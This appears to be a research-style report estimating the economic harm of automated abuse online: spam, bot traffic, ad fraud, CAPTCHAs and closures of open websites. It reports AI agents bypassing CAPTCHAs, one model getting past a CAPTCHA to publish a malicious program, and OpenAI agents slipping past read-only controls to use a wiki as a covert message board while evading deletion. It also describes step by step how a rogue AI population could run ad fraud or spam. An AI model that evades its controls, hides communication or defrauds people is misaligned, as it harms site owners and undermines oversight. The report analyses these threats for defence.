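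Storm also used spam to spread. The team tracked about 122 million emails that posed as electronic postcards or April Fool jokes, and 541 recipients ran the advertised program, one for every 226,000 emails. At that rate, the whole botnet would have added 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. A rogue AI population could recruit devices in the same way, although developers have had 18 years to improve spam filters since then. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and their 28 sales are a small sample.

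*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) uses infiltration studies of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, a cost multiplier of about 100, and adding other countries' costs would raise it. Anderson and colleagues' figures for the same period imply a multiplier of only about 3.5, mainly because they include only the roughly $1 billion spent worldwide on preventing spam.

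In a working-paper version of their article, Reiley and Rao compared spam with other ways of profiting at other people's expense. They estimated that spam's ratio of cost to society to private gain was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution. This implies that a car thief costs society about $33 for each dollar gained, and that a driver's pollution costs at most about a dollar for each dollar of benefit. The comparison is rough because the working paper divides the cost of spam by spammers' profit, while the published article divides it by their revenue.

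The $20 billion figure is at least plausible. If 200 million Americans valued their time at $20 an hour, that sum would equal five hours each per year, or about 50 seconds a day, spent deleting junk and searching the spam folder for real messages. The figure also includes companies' spending on filters, so the time needed to reach it is lower.

### How filters made spam tolerable

Spam made up 80–90% of all email in the years around 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). At 85%, there were 567 junk messages for every 100 genuine ones, and having to sort them by hand would have made email almost unusable. A filter that stops 99.5% of junk cuts the 567 to about three.

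Filters combine two methods. Blocklists record the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, so an email provider can refuse their messages without reading them. About 41,000 Storm machines reported on their deliveries, and 81% of them were on one widely used blocklist. Most of these were listed before the team saw them receive orders, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. The second method examines the message itself. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam on arrival, while Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to the junk folder.

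The yearly cost of filtering is uncertain. Anderson and colleagues' figure of more than $1 billion is probably a minimum, and *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes a "multi-billion dollar anti-spam industry". Spam also does harm that doesn't appear in any budget. Reiley and Rao point out that large providers can fight it more cheaply per user, which has helped to concentrate email among a few companies.

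Filters also discard some genuine messages. Somebody who receives 40 genuine messages a day would lose one every 25 days if the filter removed 0.1% of them, and one every two or three days if it removed 1%. A stricter filter catches more spam but also discards more genuine messages.

Doubling the amount of spam in the example would raise the number of junk messages per 100 genuine ones from three to six. If the amount stayed the same but the filter stopped only 95% of it, the number would rise to 28, the same as if spammers sent ten times as much. A rogue AI population could therefore do more harm by writing spam that filters miss than by sending more ordinary spam.

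### Why counts of bot traffic disagree

A bot is a program that uses the internet automatically. FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) quotes examples of useful bots, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines, and of hostile ones that try out stolen passwords or post spam. The best-known counts of bot traffic come from Cloudflare, which relays web traffic for millions of sites, and Imperva, which protects websites and is part of the French group Thales. Both companies sell tools for blocking bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about bots.

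Bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to Cloudflare data compiled in TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Their share of requests for web pages alone was higher, at 57.4% in early June, according to Cloudflare data cited in PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026). Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) reports that bots made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before.

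| Measurer and period | What it counts | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | all web requests | 35.5% |
| Cloudflare, early June 2026 | requests for web pages only | 57.4% |
| Imperva, 2025 | all web traffic, including apps | 53% |

Cloudflare's two figures differ because a browser fetches a page and then its pictures, fonts and scripts, while many bots fetch only the text. Assuming every request belonged to a page view, the two figures would agree if a person's page view generated about two and a half times as many requests as a bot's.

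Measured by page requests, bots were already ahead of people in 2025, and their lead had hardly changed by June 2026. People's share was 43.5% in 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%*, and 42.6% in June 2026. The bots' 57.4% share that month was nevertheless reported as the moment when they overtook people, which Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected until 2027.

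Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, warns against averaging Cloudflare's page figure with Imperva's, because Imperva also counts traffic from apps and other software. Cloudflare's figure for all requests is closer in scope, but it was about 30% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with Imperva's 53% for the year. The companies probably recognise bots differently and see different kinds of site. Site owners who pay for special protection against bots are likely to be those who already have trouble with them.

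Counting visits instead of requests would also change bots' share of traffic. Suppose 100 people each open five pages on a site and one bot opens 500. The bot makes half of the page requests but about 1% of the visits. Bots' share of data transferred would differ too, since one 3-gigabyte film uses as much data as 30,000 pages of 100 kilobytes each. Cloudflare's page figure leaves out video streaming, gaming, email and mobile apps, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*.

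Telling wanted bots from hostile ones is harder than counting bots. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, the company approves bots by hand for its "verified" list if they identify themselves and follow its guidelines. An unlisted bot may be hostile, or its operator may never have applied. Google's crawler is also hard to classify, because it collects pages both for Google's search engine, which most site owners want, and for training AI models, which many do not. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists the crawler separately because it makes so many requests.

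Users' own AI agents make it even harder to sort good bots from bad. An agent comparing air fares for a customer may send the same requests as a program copying an airline's prices for a competitor. Thales treats AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots, and puts bad bots at 40% of internet traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. But Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) warns that intent is becoming harder to detect. If so, the 40% figure must depend heavily on how the company classifies doubtful cases.

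### From a false page view to an advertiser's payment

Bots can also earn money by pretending to be an audience. The best-documented scheme is Methbot, which Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian living in Bulgaria, ran from September 2014 to December 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) describes how it worked:

1. Zhukov's company posed as an advertising network, a business that places other companies' advertisements on websites. It rented about 2,000 servers in data centres.
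2. A server loaded an almost blank page with a space for an advertisement. The page carried the address of a real publisher, such as *The New York Times*.
3. The server offered the space for sale through an automated auction, along with false information that a person at home in the United States had just opened the page. To support this, the gang had leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered many of them as belonging to household internet providers.
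4. Buying platforms bid on behalf of advertisers, and the auction ended within milliseconds.
5. The winner's advertisement loaded on the blank page. Software moved an imaginary mouse, scrolled, and played videos for 60 to 90 seconds, because many advertisers refused to pay for videos that nobody had watched for long.
6. The advertiser's money passed through the buying platform, the selling platform and other advertising networks to Zhukov's company. The businesses in between took fees.

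A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising* reports that the victims paid more than $7 million. Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million, which implies that the gang took in about $6.4 million. The victims therefore lost slightly more than the gang took in, a multiplier a little above 1, excluding what the industry spends on detecting fraud.

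When the scheme came to light, White Ops, a bot-detection company, estimated that Methbot could earn $2.6 million to $5.2 million a day. At that rate, the gang would have made its $7 million in less than three days instead of 27 months. White Ops multiplied the number of advertisements Methbot could show by an average price of $13 per thousand (Krebs on Security, 2016), so its estimate implies 200 to 400 million views a day.

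The indictment gives the gang's own records for one day in October 2016. The gang's servers offered advertising space 442 million times, but advertisements loaded only 16 million times, and the gang earned $56,000, or $3.50 per thousand views. White Ops had therefore assumed 12 to 25 times as many views and nearly four times the price. Intermediaries' fees might explain some of the difference in price. The scheme may also have grown between October and December, when Zhukov offered a possible partner 20 to 50 million views a day, but that is still far below 200 million.

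White Ops estimated what Methbot could earn, but eWeek's *Methbot Ad Fraud Attack Stealing Millions of Dollars Every Day* presented the estimate as money the gang was already making. Industry-wide totals can contain the same error if they multiply the number of suspicious views by a typical price without checking that an advertiser paid for each view.

Proven losses understate fraud because they cover only schemes that prosecutors could trace to particular people. The same indictment describes a second operation, 3ve, which allegedly received $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017, bringing the total for the two to about $36 million. Axios' *Authorities stop giant digital ad fraud scheme* (2018) quotes the journalist Craig Silverman's description of an industry "stealing billions with impunity". If these schemes made up 1% of all advertising fraud over the period, the total would have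 been $3.6 billion, and at 10% it would have been $360 million. Nobody knows the true share, so the court cases can't rule out losses in the billions, but they cast doubt on figures derived from what bots could theoretically earn.

### What a rogue AI population would add

A rogue AI population would add little to the automated traffic the web already handles. Zhou and Freeman calculate that two million hijacked household devices could run 133,000 copies of a model. If each copy opened a web page every minute, together they would send about 2,200 requests a second. Cloudflare alone handles more than 129 million a second at peak, about 60,000 times as many (Cloudflare, 2025).

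The agents could also write simple scripts that send requests without using the model. One request a second from each of the two million devices would equal 1.6% of Cloudflare's peak. If each reply contained 100 kilobytes and cost the website 5 cents per gigabyte, websites would pay a total of about $300 million a year, which is under 2% of Rao and Reiley's estimate for spam. Large sites pay less per gigabyte, but a small site that attracted a large share of the requests would bear a much heavier burden.

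Email gives a similar result. At the TV boxes' speed of 0.39 tokens a second, writing a 100-token message takes about four minutes, so 133,000 copies could write at most 45 million a day. The 2008 study implies that Storm sent about 1.2 billion pharmacy emails a day during its campaign, roughly 27 times as many. Even if individually written emails got past filters ten times as often, fewer would reach inboxes than Storm's did. But they would probably be more persuasive, and agents on stolen data-centre chips could write far more of them.

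Advertising fraud could be a better use of hijacked household devices than running a model on them. According to the indictment, 3ve's botnet had 1.7 million infected computers at one point, so its $29 million over 17 months works out at about $1 per computer per month. CISA's *3ve*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, instead describes 1.7 million internet addresses, some of them hijacked without infecting a computer, so the income per machine is uncertain. At $1 per device per month, two million devices would earn $24 million a year, compared with about $1 million for the computing power they could supply. Advertising fraud also depends on household addresses. These devices have genuine ones, which data-centre servers lack, and Zhukov had to fake hundreds of thousands of them.

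Still, the agents would have trouble collecting the money. Both gangs had registered companies, contracts with other advertising networks and corporate bank accounts. A rogue agent would need a person to front such a company, or forged documents good enough to open and keep its accounts. Payment could also be slow. One network paid 3ve's operators more than $340,000 in March for December's traffic, and a delay like that would leave months to discover the fraud and withhold the money.

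Using an AI model to imitate each viewer would rarely pay either. At $3.50 per thousand views, a fake view earns about a third of a cent, less than a quarter of what a conversation cost in Squire's scam trial. Agents would probably profit more from writing and updating scripts that imitate people. Zhukov's programmers spent more than a year on realistic mouse movements, and an agent could test many more variations in that time.

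The more closely bots resembled people, the more they would cost everybody else, because advertisers pay for false views they cannot detect. Suppose an advertiser will pay $10 for 1,000 views by real people, but 10% of the views on offer are false, so that $10 buys only 900 real ones. Once advertisers know this, they will offer $9 for 1,000 views, and an honest publisher will earn 10% less even if no bot has ever visited its site. To get the full price, the publisher has to prove that its readers are human, which usually means paying a company to check them.

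## The burden of proving that one is human

Publishers and banks pay companies to tell people from bots, but users do much of the work by picking out pictures of buses, copying codes from text messages and photographing their passports. Verification friction is the time, failures and exclusions that these checks impose on legitimate people. It is part of the burden of defence, but little of it appears in anybody's accounts, because users' time is unpaid and many of those who fail the checks leave.

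### Why better bots lead to more refusals

Every check admits some bots and refuses some people. If a website scores each visitor on how human they seem and turns away everyone below a cut-off, raising the cut-off stops more bots but also more people.

Suppose a website scores its visitors to tell people from bots. People's scores and bots' scores each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation (a measure of spread), and the two averages are four standard deviations apart. A cut-off that refuses 1% of people then admits about 5% of bots. If better bots halve the distance between the averages, a cut-off that refuses the same share of people will admit more bots.

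| Situation | People refused | Bots admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original bots | 1% | 5% |
| Better bots, website refuses as few people as before | 1% | 63% |
| Better bots, website accepts equal error rates | 16% | 16% |
| Better bots, website admits as few bots as before | 37% | 5% |

Bots can also keep trying. A bot that passes 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, which may take few resources, while a person may give up after two. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) compares a good test to a bear-proof rubbish bin, which must keep out the cleverest attacker but still open for the least able person.

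Short delays and small error rates add up when checks are common. If people faced a billion checks a day and each took 10 seconds, they would spend about 2.8 million hours a day on them, or a billion hours a year. A false refusal rate of 1% would mean 10 million wrongful refusals a day. If the same people kept failing, fewer than 10 million would be affected, but each would be worse off.

### What puzzles cost people

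The most familiar check is the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of 1,400 paid online workers, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs in total, with published results of bot attacks.

| Test | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Bots' time (seconds) | Bots' accuracy |
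|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, ticking a box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, choosing images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, choosing images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the bots' performance, because their figures come from the best attack on each type of test. The human accuracy for distorted text is also only a proxy based on how often people shown the same image gave the same answer. That rate rose from 65% to 85% on average when the researchers ignored capitalization. Still, people failed the image tests at least about a fifth of the time, so a website that allowed only one attempt would turn away many customers.

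Older people took longer, by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds more at 70 than at 20. Blind people often have to use audio tests instead. In an earlier study that the paper cites, audio tests took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text.

When the team recorded dropouts, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) quit, even though they were being paid. People who encountered CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. The forms were themselves tedious, so the 30% is not an estimate of how many customers a real website loses by using CAPTCHAs.

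*Dazed & Confused*, by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), timed people who did not know they were in a study. Over 13 months, 3,625 people, mostly students at the University of California, Irvine, solved 9,141 reCAPTCHAs while creating accounts or recovering passwords. Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds on average and choosing images 10.4 seconds. Only about one session in five included images, so the overall average was 3.53 seconds.

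The paper also estimates that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion at $7.50 an hour, roughly the US federal minimum wage. The calculation assumes 100 million tests a day for 14 years, with each test taking 9.8 seconds in the first five years, when people had to read distorted text, and 3.53 seconds after that.

The 100 million is the least reliable of these numbers. It comes from a 2010 web page that the paper cites once as a count of daily users and once as a count of daily tests, and use has probably grown since then. The students were also young and quick. Valuing time at $20 an hour would raise the total to about $16 billion. But $6.1 billion over 14 years is about $440 million a year, or 2% of Rao and Reiley's yearly estimate for spam. Unless the number of tests is many times higher than the paper assumes, solving time alone is a modest cost.

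A CAPTCHA that a bot can solve may still slow it down, so Searles and his co-authors go too far in concluding that reCAPTCHA provides no real security. Attackers also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, which adds a small cost to each false account.

### How well AI models solve them

Recent AI models do well on some puzzles and badly on others. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people solved 94.1% of them, while three commercial models solved between 49% and 69%. Training raised the score of a small open-weight model from 11.4% to 71.7%. Before training, it had failed mostly because it did not submit an answer, which was evidently easy to fix. The team has published the trained model, so a rogue agent could use it without depending on any provider.

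Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle makes it much harder for an agent to pass. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles on plain pages but 62% of harder versions. On the eight puzzle types where the researchers could check the agent's clicks and drags, its score fell from 88% to 24% with that check. The best model on that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. However, these models had not practised moving a mouse like a person, and Zhukov's programmers were already faking mouse movements in 2016.

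A CAPTCHA also delayed Claude Mythos 5 during a security test but did not stop it from publishing a malicious program. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, reports that hundreds of pages of the model's 1,022-page transcript deal with getting past the CAPTCHA. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a Claude model that reconsidered the same few images for so long that the CAPTCHA expired. 爱范儿 reports that GPT-6 passed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, including one where the player must park a car.

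Defenders can invent new puzzles. People passed those in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) 98.8% of the time, while the agents tested, running on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly failed. Newer models may do better, and attackers can adapt. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a study of a solver that combines a fast image detector with a slower, more general model. The defender could alter the images until the detector's accuracy fell to zero, but the general model still recognised them, and the detector learned from its answers. In a simulated year of monthly changes, the solver recovered every time. People would also have to get used to every new kind of puzzle.

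### Scoring devices and asking for documents

Many websites now check the visitor's device and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. According to Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, reCAPTCHA's checkbox uses tracking cookies (small files that identify a browser), browsing history and details such as screen size. A later version returns a score and leaves the website's operator to decide what to do with it. The 2023 team inspected 200 popular websites and found that 68 used some form of reCAPTCHA and 12 had CAPTCHA code but showed no test.

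This kind of check takes users little or no time but somewhat reduces their privacy. It also disadvantages people who try to protect their privacy by deleting cookies or using Tor, a browser and network that hide a visitor's location. The evidence that Tor users get more and harder tests is anecdotal, but one would expect this from scores that depend on tracking. People who control a computer by voice or with special switches may also produce unusual mouse and keyboard signals.

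A rogue AI population could make such scores less reliable for ordinary households. An agent on a hijacked home computer would share the computer owner's internet address and perhaps their cookies, so it would look more human than an agent in a data centre. Once website operators noticed the abuse, they would distrust that address, and everyone in the household would face more checks.

Phone and document checks require something that is harder to copy. In one case, Mythos 5 could not register an email address because it could not get the phone number it needed. A text-message code may take a user half a minute, and an identity check several minutes. Both link the account to a phone or a legal identity, which can be dangerous for people who need anonymity. People with no phone of their own can't receive a code, and some apps do not run on old phones. Undocumented migrants and others without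 accepted papers may be unable to pass a document check at all. If 2% of a service's 100 million users lacked the required document, the check would shut out two million people. Agents can use cheap deepfakes, which get past standard checks more than half the time.

Reddit, the discussion site, combined several of these methods in March 2026. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes a plan to label permitted bots and verify some users. Only accounts that show signs of automation have to prove they are human, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. They can use passkeys (login keys stored on a device) or other tools. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes the chief executive's aim to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is", though age-verification rules in Britain,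 Australia and some US states may require identity documents. In October Reddit announced that people would have to log in even to read the site, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

### Proving personhood without giving a name

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a person without saying who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link what that person does on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

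The holder shows the issuer evidence that they are human, for example by appearing in person or presenting a tax number. The issuer then puts a credential on the holder's phone or computer. When the holder signs up to a website, the device produces a mathematical proof that it has a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that works only on that website. If the website bans the pseudonym, the holder cannot use the same credential to come back under another name.

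The design assumes that AI systems can't turn up in person or break the cryptography, but it doesn't assume that a person operates every account. An agent could steal a credential from a hijacked phone or pay somebody for the use of one, much as thieves recruit money mules. But if each credential allows one account per website, an agent with 1,000 stolen credentials can open at most 1,000 accounts on a given site, whereas a bot that can solve a puzzle can keep opening accounts indefinitely.

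Personhood credentials would therefore ease the trade-off between blocking humans and admitting AI agents, but only for people who have the credentials. Everyone else would depend on websites offering another way in. Adler and colleagues name equitable access as one of the main risks and recommend having several issuers, so that somebody without a passport could use another kind of evidence. But if one issuer is careless, agents will get their credentials there, so every issuer has to be reasonably strict.

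World is the most prominent commercial attempt to build such a system. It plans to use the proceeds of a token sale to expand its World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina (2026) in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. In October it launched tools for banks, as Singal (2026) describes in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. Its app is available in more than 150 countries, but full proof of personhood still requires a visit to an Orb, World's eye-scanning device, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. These announcements show where World wants people to use the system, but they don't show how many people use it.

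If visiting an Orb takes an hour, including travel, it takes as long as about 1,000 reCAPTCHAs at 3.53 seconds each, or nearly three years of solving one a day. The visit could be worthwhile for somebody who lives nearby and faces many checks, but it isn't for somebody who lives a day's journey away. A person who cannot travel may have no way to enrol.

### Declined payments and locked accounts

Shops face the same two errors when they decide whether to accept a card payment. At the 2% refusal rate that Anderson and colleagues assumed, a shop with 10 million genuine orders of $50 each would refuse 200,000 and lose $10 million in sales. The 2% assumption is old, and false refusals are hard to measure because a shop can't easily tell an honest customer who gives up from a thief who does.

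A sensible shop will refuse some orders that it knows are probably honest. If it buys goods for $80 and sells them for $100, it gains $20 from an honest order and loses $80 on a fraudulent one. It should refuse any order with more than a 20% chance of fraud, so up to four out of five of the customers it turns away could be honest. With a 5% profit margin, that rises to 19 out of 20.

More attempted fraud can therefore push a whole group of honest customers over the limit. Suppose a shop with the 20% margin gets 100 honest orders and 10 fraudulent ones from new customers who want fast delivery to a new address. About 9% are fraudulent, so the shop accepts them all. If agents triple the fraudulent orders to 30, the share rises to 23%. The shop now does better by refusing the whole group, so 100 honest people lose their orders because of 20 more fraud attempts. Better screening would save some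 of those orders, unless the agents learned to imitate the customers who placed them.

Wrongly locked accounts may do more harm per case. Someone whose bank locks their account may be unable to pay rent, and someone who loses an email account can be unable to reset their passwords for many other services. Companies rarely publish how many accounts they lock by mistake, so there is no good basis for estimating a worldwide total.

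### Checks that most people never see

The average time people spend on checks will probably fall as puzzles disappear, because most people will hardly notice the newer checks. In the Irvine study, four out of five sessions needed only a click. If 95% of a billion daily checks were invisible and the other 5% took 30 seconds each, people would spend about 420,000 hours a day on them instead of 2.8 million.

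But the remaining burden could keep falling on the same people. If 50 million users each met 20 checks a day, and the same 5% of users always looked suspicious, 2.5 million people would spend 10 minutes a day on tests, or 61 hours a year. The other users would spend no time on tests and might not know the problem existed.

Better bots would also make more people look suspicious. If websites had to challenge 20% of visitors instead of 5%, people would spend an extra 1.25 million hours a day on challenges, or about 460 million hours a year. At $7.50 an hour, that time is worth $3.4 billion. A rogue AI population could impose this cost on people without stealing anything from them.

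At a given error rate, invisible checks refuse as many people as visible ones, and they can make a refusal harder to challenge. Someone who fails a puzzle can ask for another, but someone with a low hidden score may see only an error message and have no way to find out what went wrong.

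## Closing open systems and losing trust online

A website owner who can no longer tell people from bots may give up on checks and withdraw the service. The owner might remove a form, require a password to edit or stop accepting work from strangers. This indirect loss also falls on people who were never attacked. They have nothing to report to the police or an insurer, so the loss doesn't appear in crime statistics, and the evidence is mostly individual cases.

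### AI agents on open websites

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that Helmut Leitner runs from Graz, Austria. For 25 years anybody could edit it, though by 2026 few people still did. On 24 May AI agents began posting lists of links there, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). OpenAI later said that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board.

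The agents were answering timed research questions, sometimes with less than 20 seconds per answer. Later groups got the same questions as earlier ones, so answers left on the wiki saved them time. OpenAI meant the agents only to read websites. Its controls apparently allowed GET requests, which normally fetch a page, and blocked most POST requests, which normally submit a form. DseWiki's old software accepted edits sent with either type of request.

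In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits to DseWiki. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, reports that they created about 4,600 pages, while people had written 2,640 since 2001. A moderator deleted the new pages by hand, about 100 a day at the peak, while the agents added about 400 a day. When the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

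The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in July, and the researchers who found them suspect that OpenAI intervened. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator needed another five weeks to finish the clean-up, which took tens of hours in all. On 4 September Leitner ended open editing, and contributors must now ask him for a password.

Thirty hours of the moderator's time at $20 an hour would be worth $600, and the agents stole no money. The loss of open editing is harder to value. It was probably small for a wiki that hardly anyone still edited, but it would be much larger for a busy one.

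These agents were not a rogue AI population, because a company ran them and could stop them. If nobody could have stopped them and they had kept adding 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted 100, the backlog would have grown by about 110,000 pages a year. A tool for deleting pages in bulk would help, but requiring a password is easier for a single volunteer.

*OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers traced the same agents to more than 20 other websites, and quotes Reuters' description of the behaviour as "closer to spam" than to hacking. The damage at each site was mostly slight. A chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher received about 30 edits (Fortune, 2026). Volunteers did much of the searching for the agents (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). The teacher and the owners of several other small sites did not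 answer messages from Reuters, so some of them may not know that the agents were there.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, had the staff to search its own records. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests that it attributes to OpenAI's agents. The edits were not on pages visible to general readers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), and the foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

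In May, the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service that lets researchers and developers query Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of facts. Half of external queries timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation closed nothing in response, but it warned that smaller organisations might be unable to afford such an investigation.

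Public bodies also rely on forms that anyone can fill in. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, described by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One false tip takes little time to check, but if agents sent a thousand a day and each took ten minutes, the police would need more than 20 full-time staff to check them. Requiring a name would stop many false tips, but it would also put off witnesses who are afraid to give one.

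### People using AI

The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Many of them sent in flaws that an AI had invented. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated in slides for a talk that these made up 30–70% of submissions, though he noted that the exact rate was hard to assess. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month.

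The invented reports then stopped, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By April the number of reports had doubled again, but 15–16% of them described real flaws, about the same share as before the flood, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI help. In May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg, quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), wrote that he was working more than ever before. The project then closed its security inbox from 1 July to 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026).

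Curl closed its inbox to security reports a second time even though the reports had improved. If each report takes three hours to check, the project spends 60 hours for each real flaw it finds when 5% of reports are real, and 20 hours when 15% are. But at either rate, checking one report a day takes about 1,100 hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. Closing the inbox was also risky, because anyone who found a serious flaw in early July had to wait a month to report it, and an attacker might have found it in the meantime.

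Publishers of writing and research have also restricted submissions. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in February 2023 after its editor, Neil Clarke, received about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks. It reopened the following month. In October 2025, the research archive arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for 2027 because, its committee said, AI had made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. Even with this limit, its public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

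In February 2026, contributors to the German-language Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban text written or edited with language models, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). The ban covers articles and discussion pages, and repeat offenders can permanently lose the right to edit, The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports. Honest contributors who write poorly in German lose some help, and people who hide their use of language models may still go unnoticed.

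It isn't always obvious whether a person or an agent is responsible. After Wikipedia's editors banned one AI agent, it published complaints about its treatment. Gizmodo reports that the agent's owner admitted he "might have suggested" the topic. Stenberg likewise blamed curl's junk reports on people's abuse of AI. A rogue AI population could send similar reports, but it would have less reason to send them to a project that no longer paid rewards.

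### Commercial crawlers

AI companies send crawlers to copy web pages for training their models or answering users' questions. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore the file. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains whose text is common in AI training data. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had spread to at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and to at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. A later count by BuzzStream, a marketing company, found that 79% of leading British and American news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler. BuzzStream counted websites rather than text, so its figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

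Blocking a crawler through robots.txt does not directly affect human readers, but it excludes researchers and archivists whose programs obey the file, while other crawlers ignore it. In slides on bot traffic, the Wikimedia Foundation describes crawlers that copied pages it had asked them not to, evaded its rate limits and hid their identities. The foundation's bandwidth use for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024.

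Bots are also more expensive to serve than people. The foundation keeps temporary copies of popular pages near readers, but a crawler that copies everything also requests obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. In 2025 the foundation reported that bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

Small archives have less capacity to spare. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), Michael Weinberg surveyed 43 libraries, museums and similar collections. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of these attributed the rise to AI training bots. Institutions with traffic problems were probably more likely to respond, so the survey shows that the strain exists but can't establish how common it is.

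Some closures would make business sense even if bots cost nothing to serve. Reddit now requires readers to log in. It also sells AI companies access to its users' posts, which are worth more if nobody can copy them for free. The Wikimedia Foundation has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* argues that such deals come close to enclosure, the fencing-off of a shared resource for private gain, even though they can look like a sensible way to recover costs. An estimate of the cost of abuse should exclude any part of a closure that the owner would have chosen anyway.

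### Why honest sellers leave

Abuse can also shrink a market without anybody closing it. George Akerlof explained how in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with the example of used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

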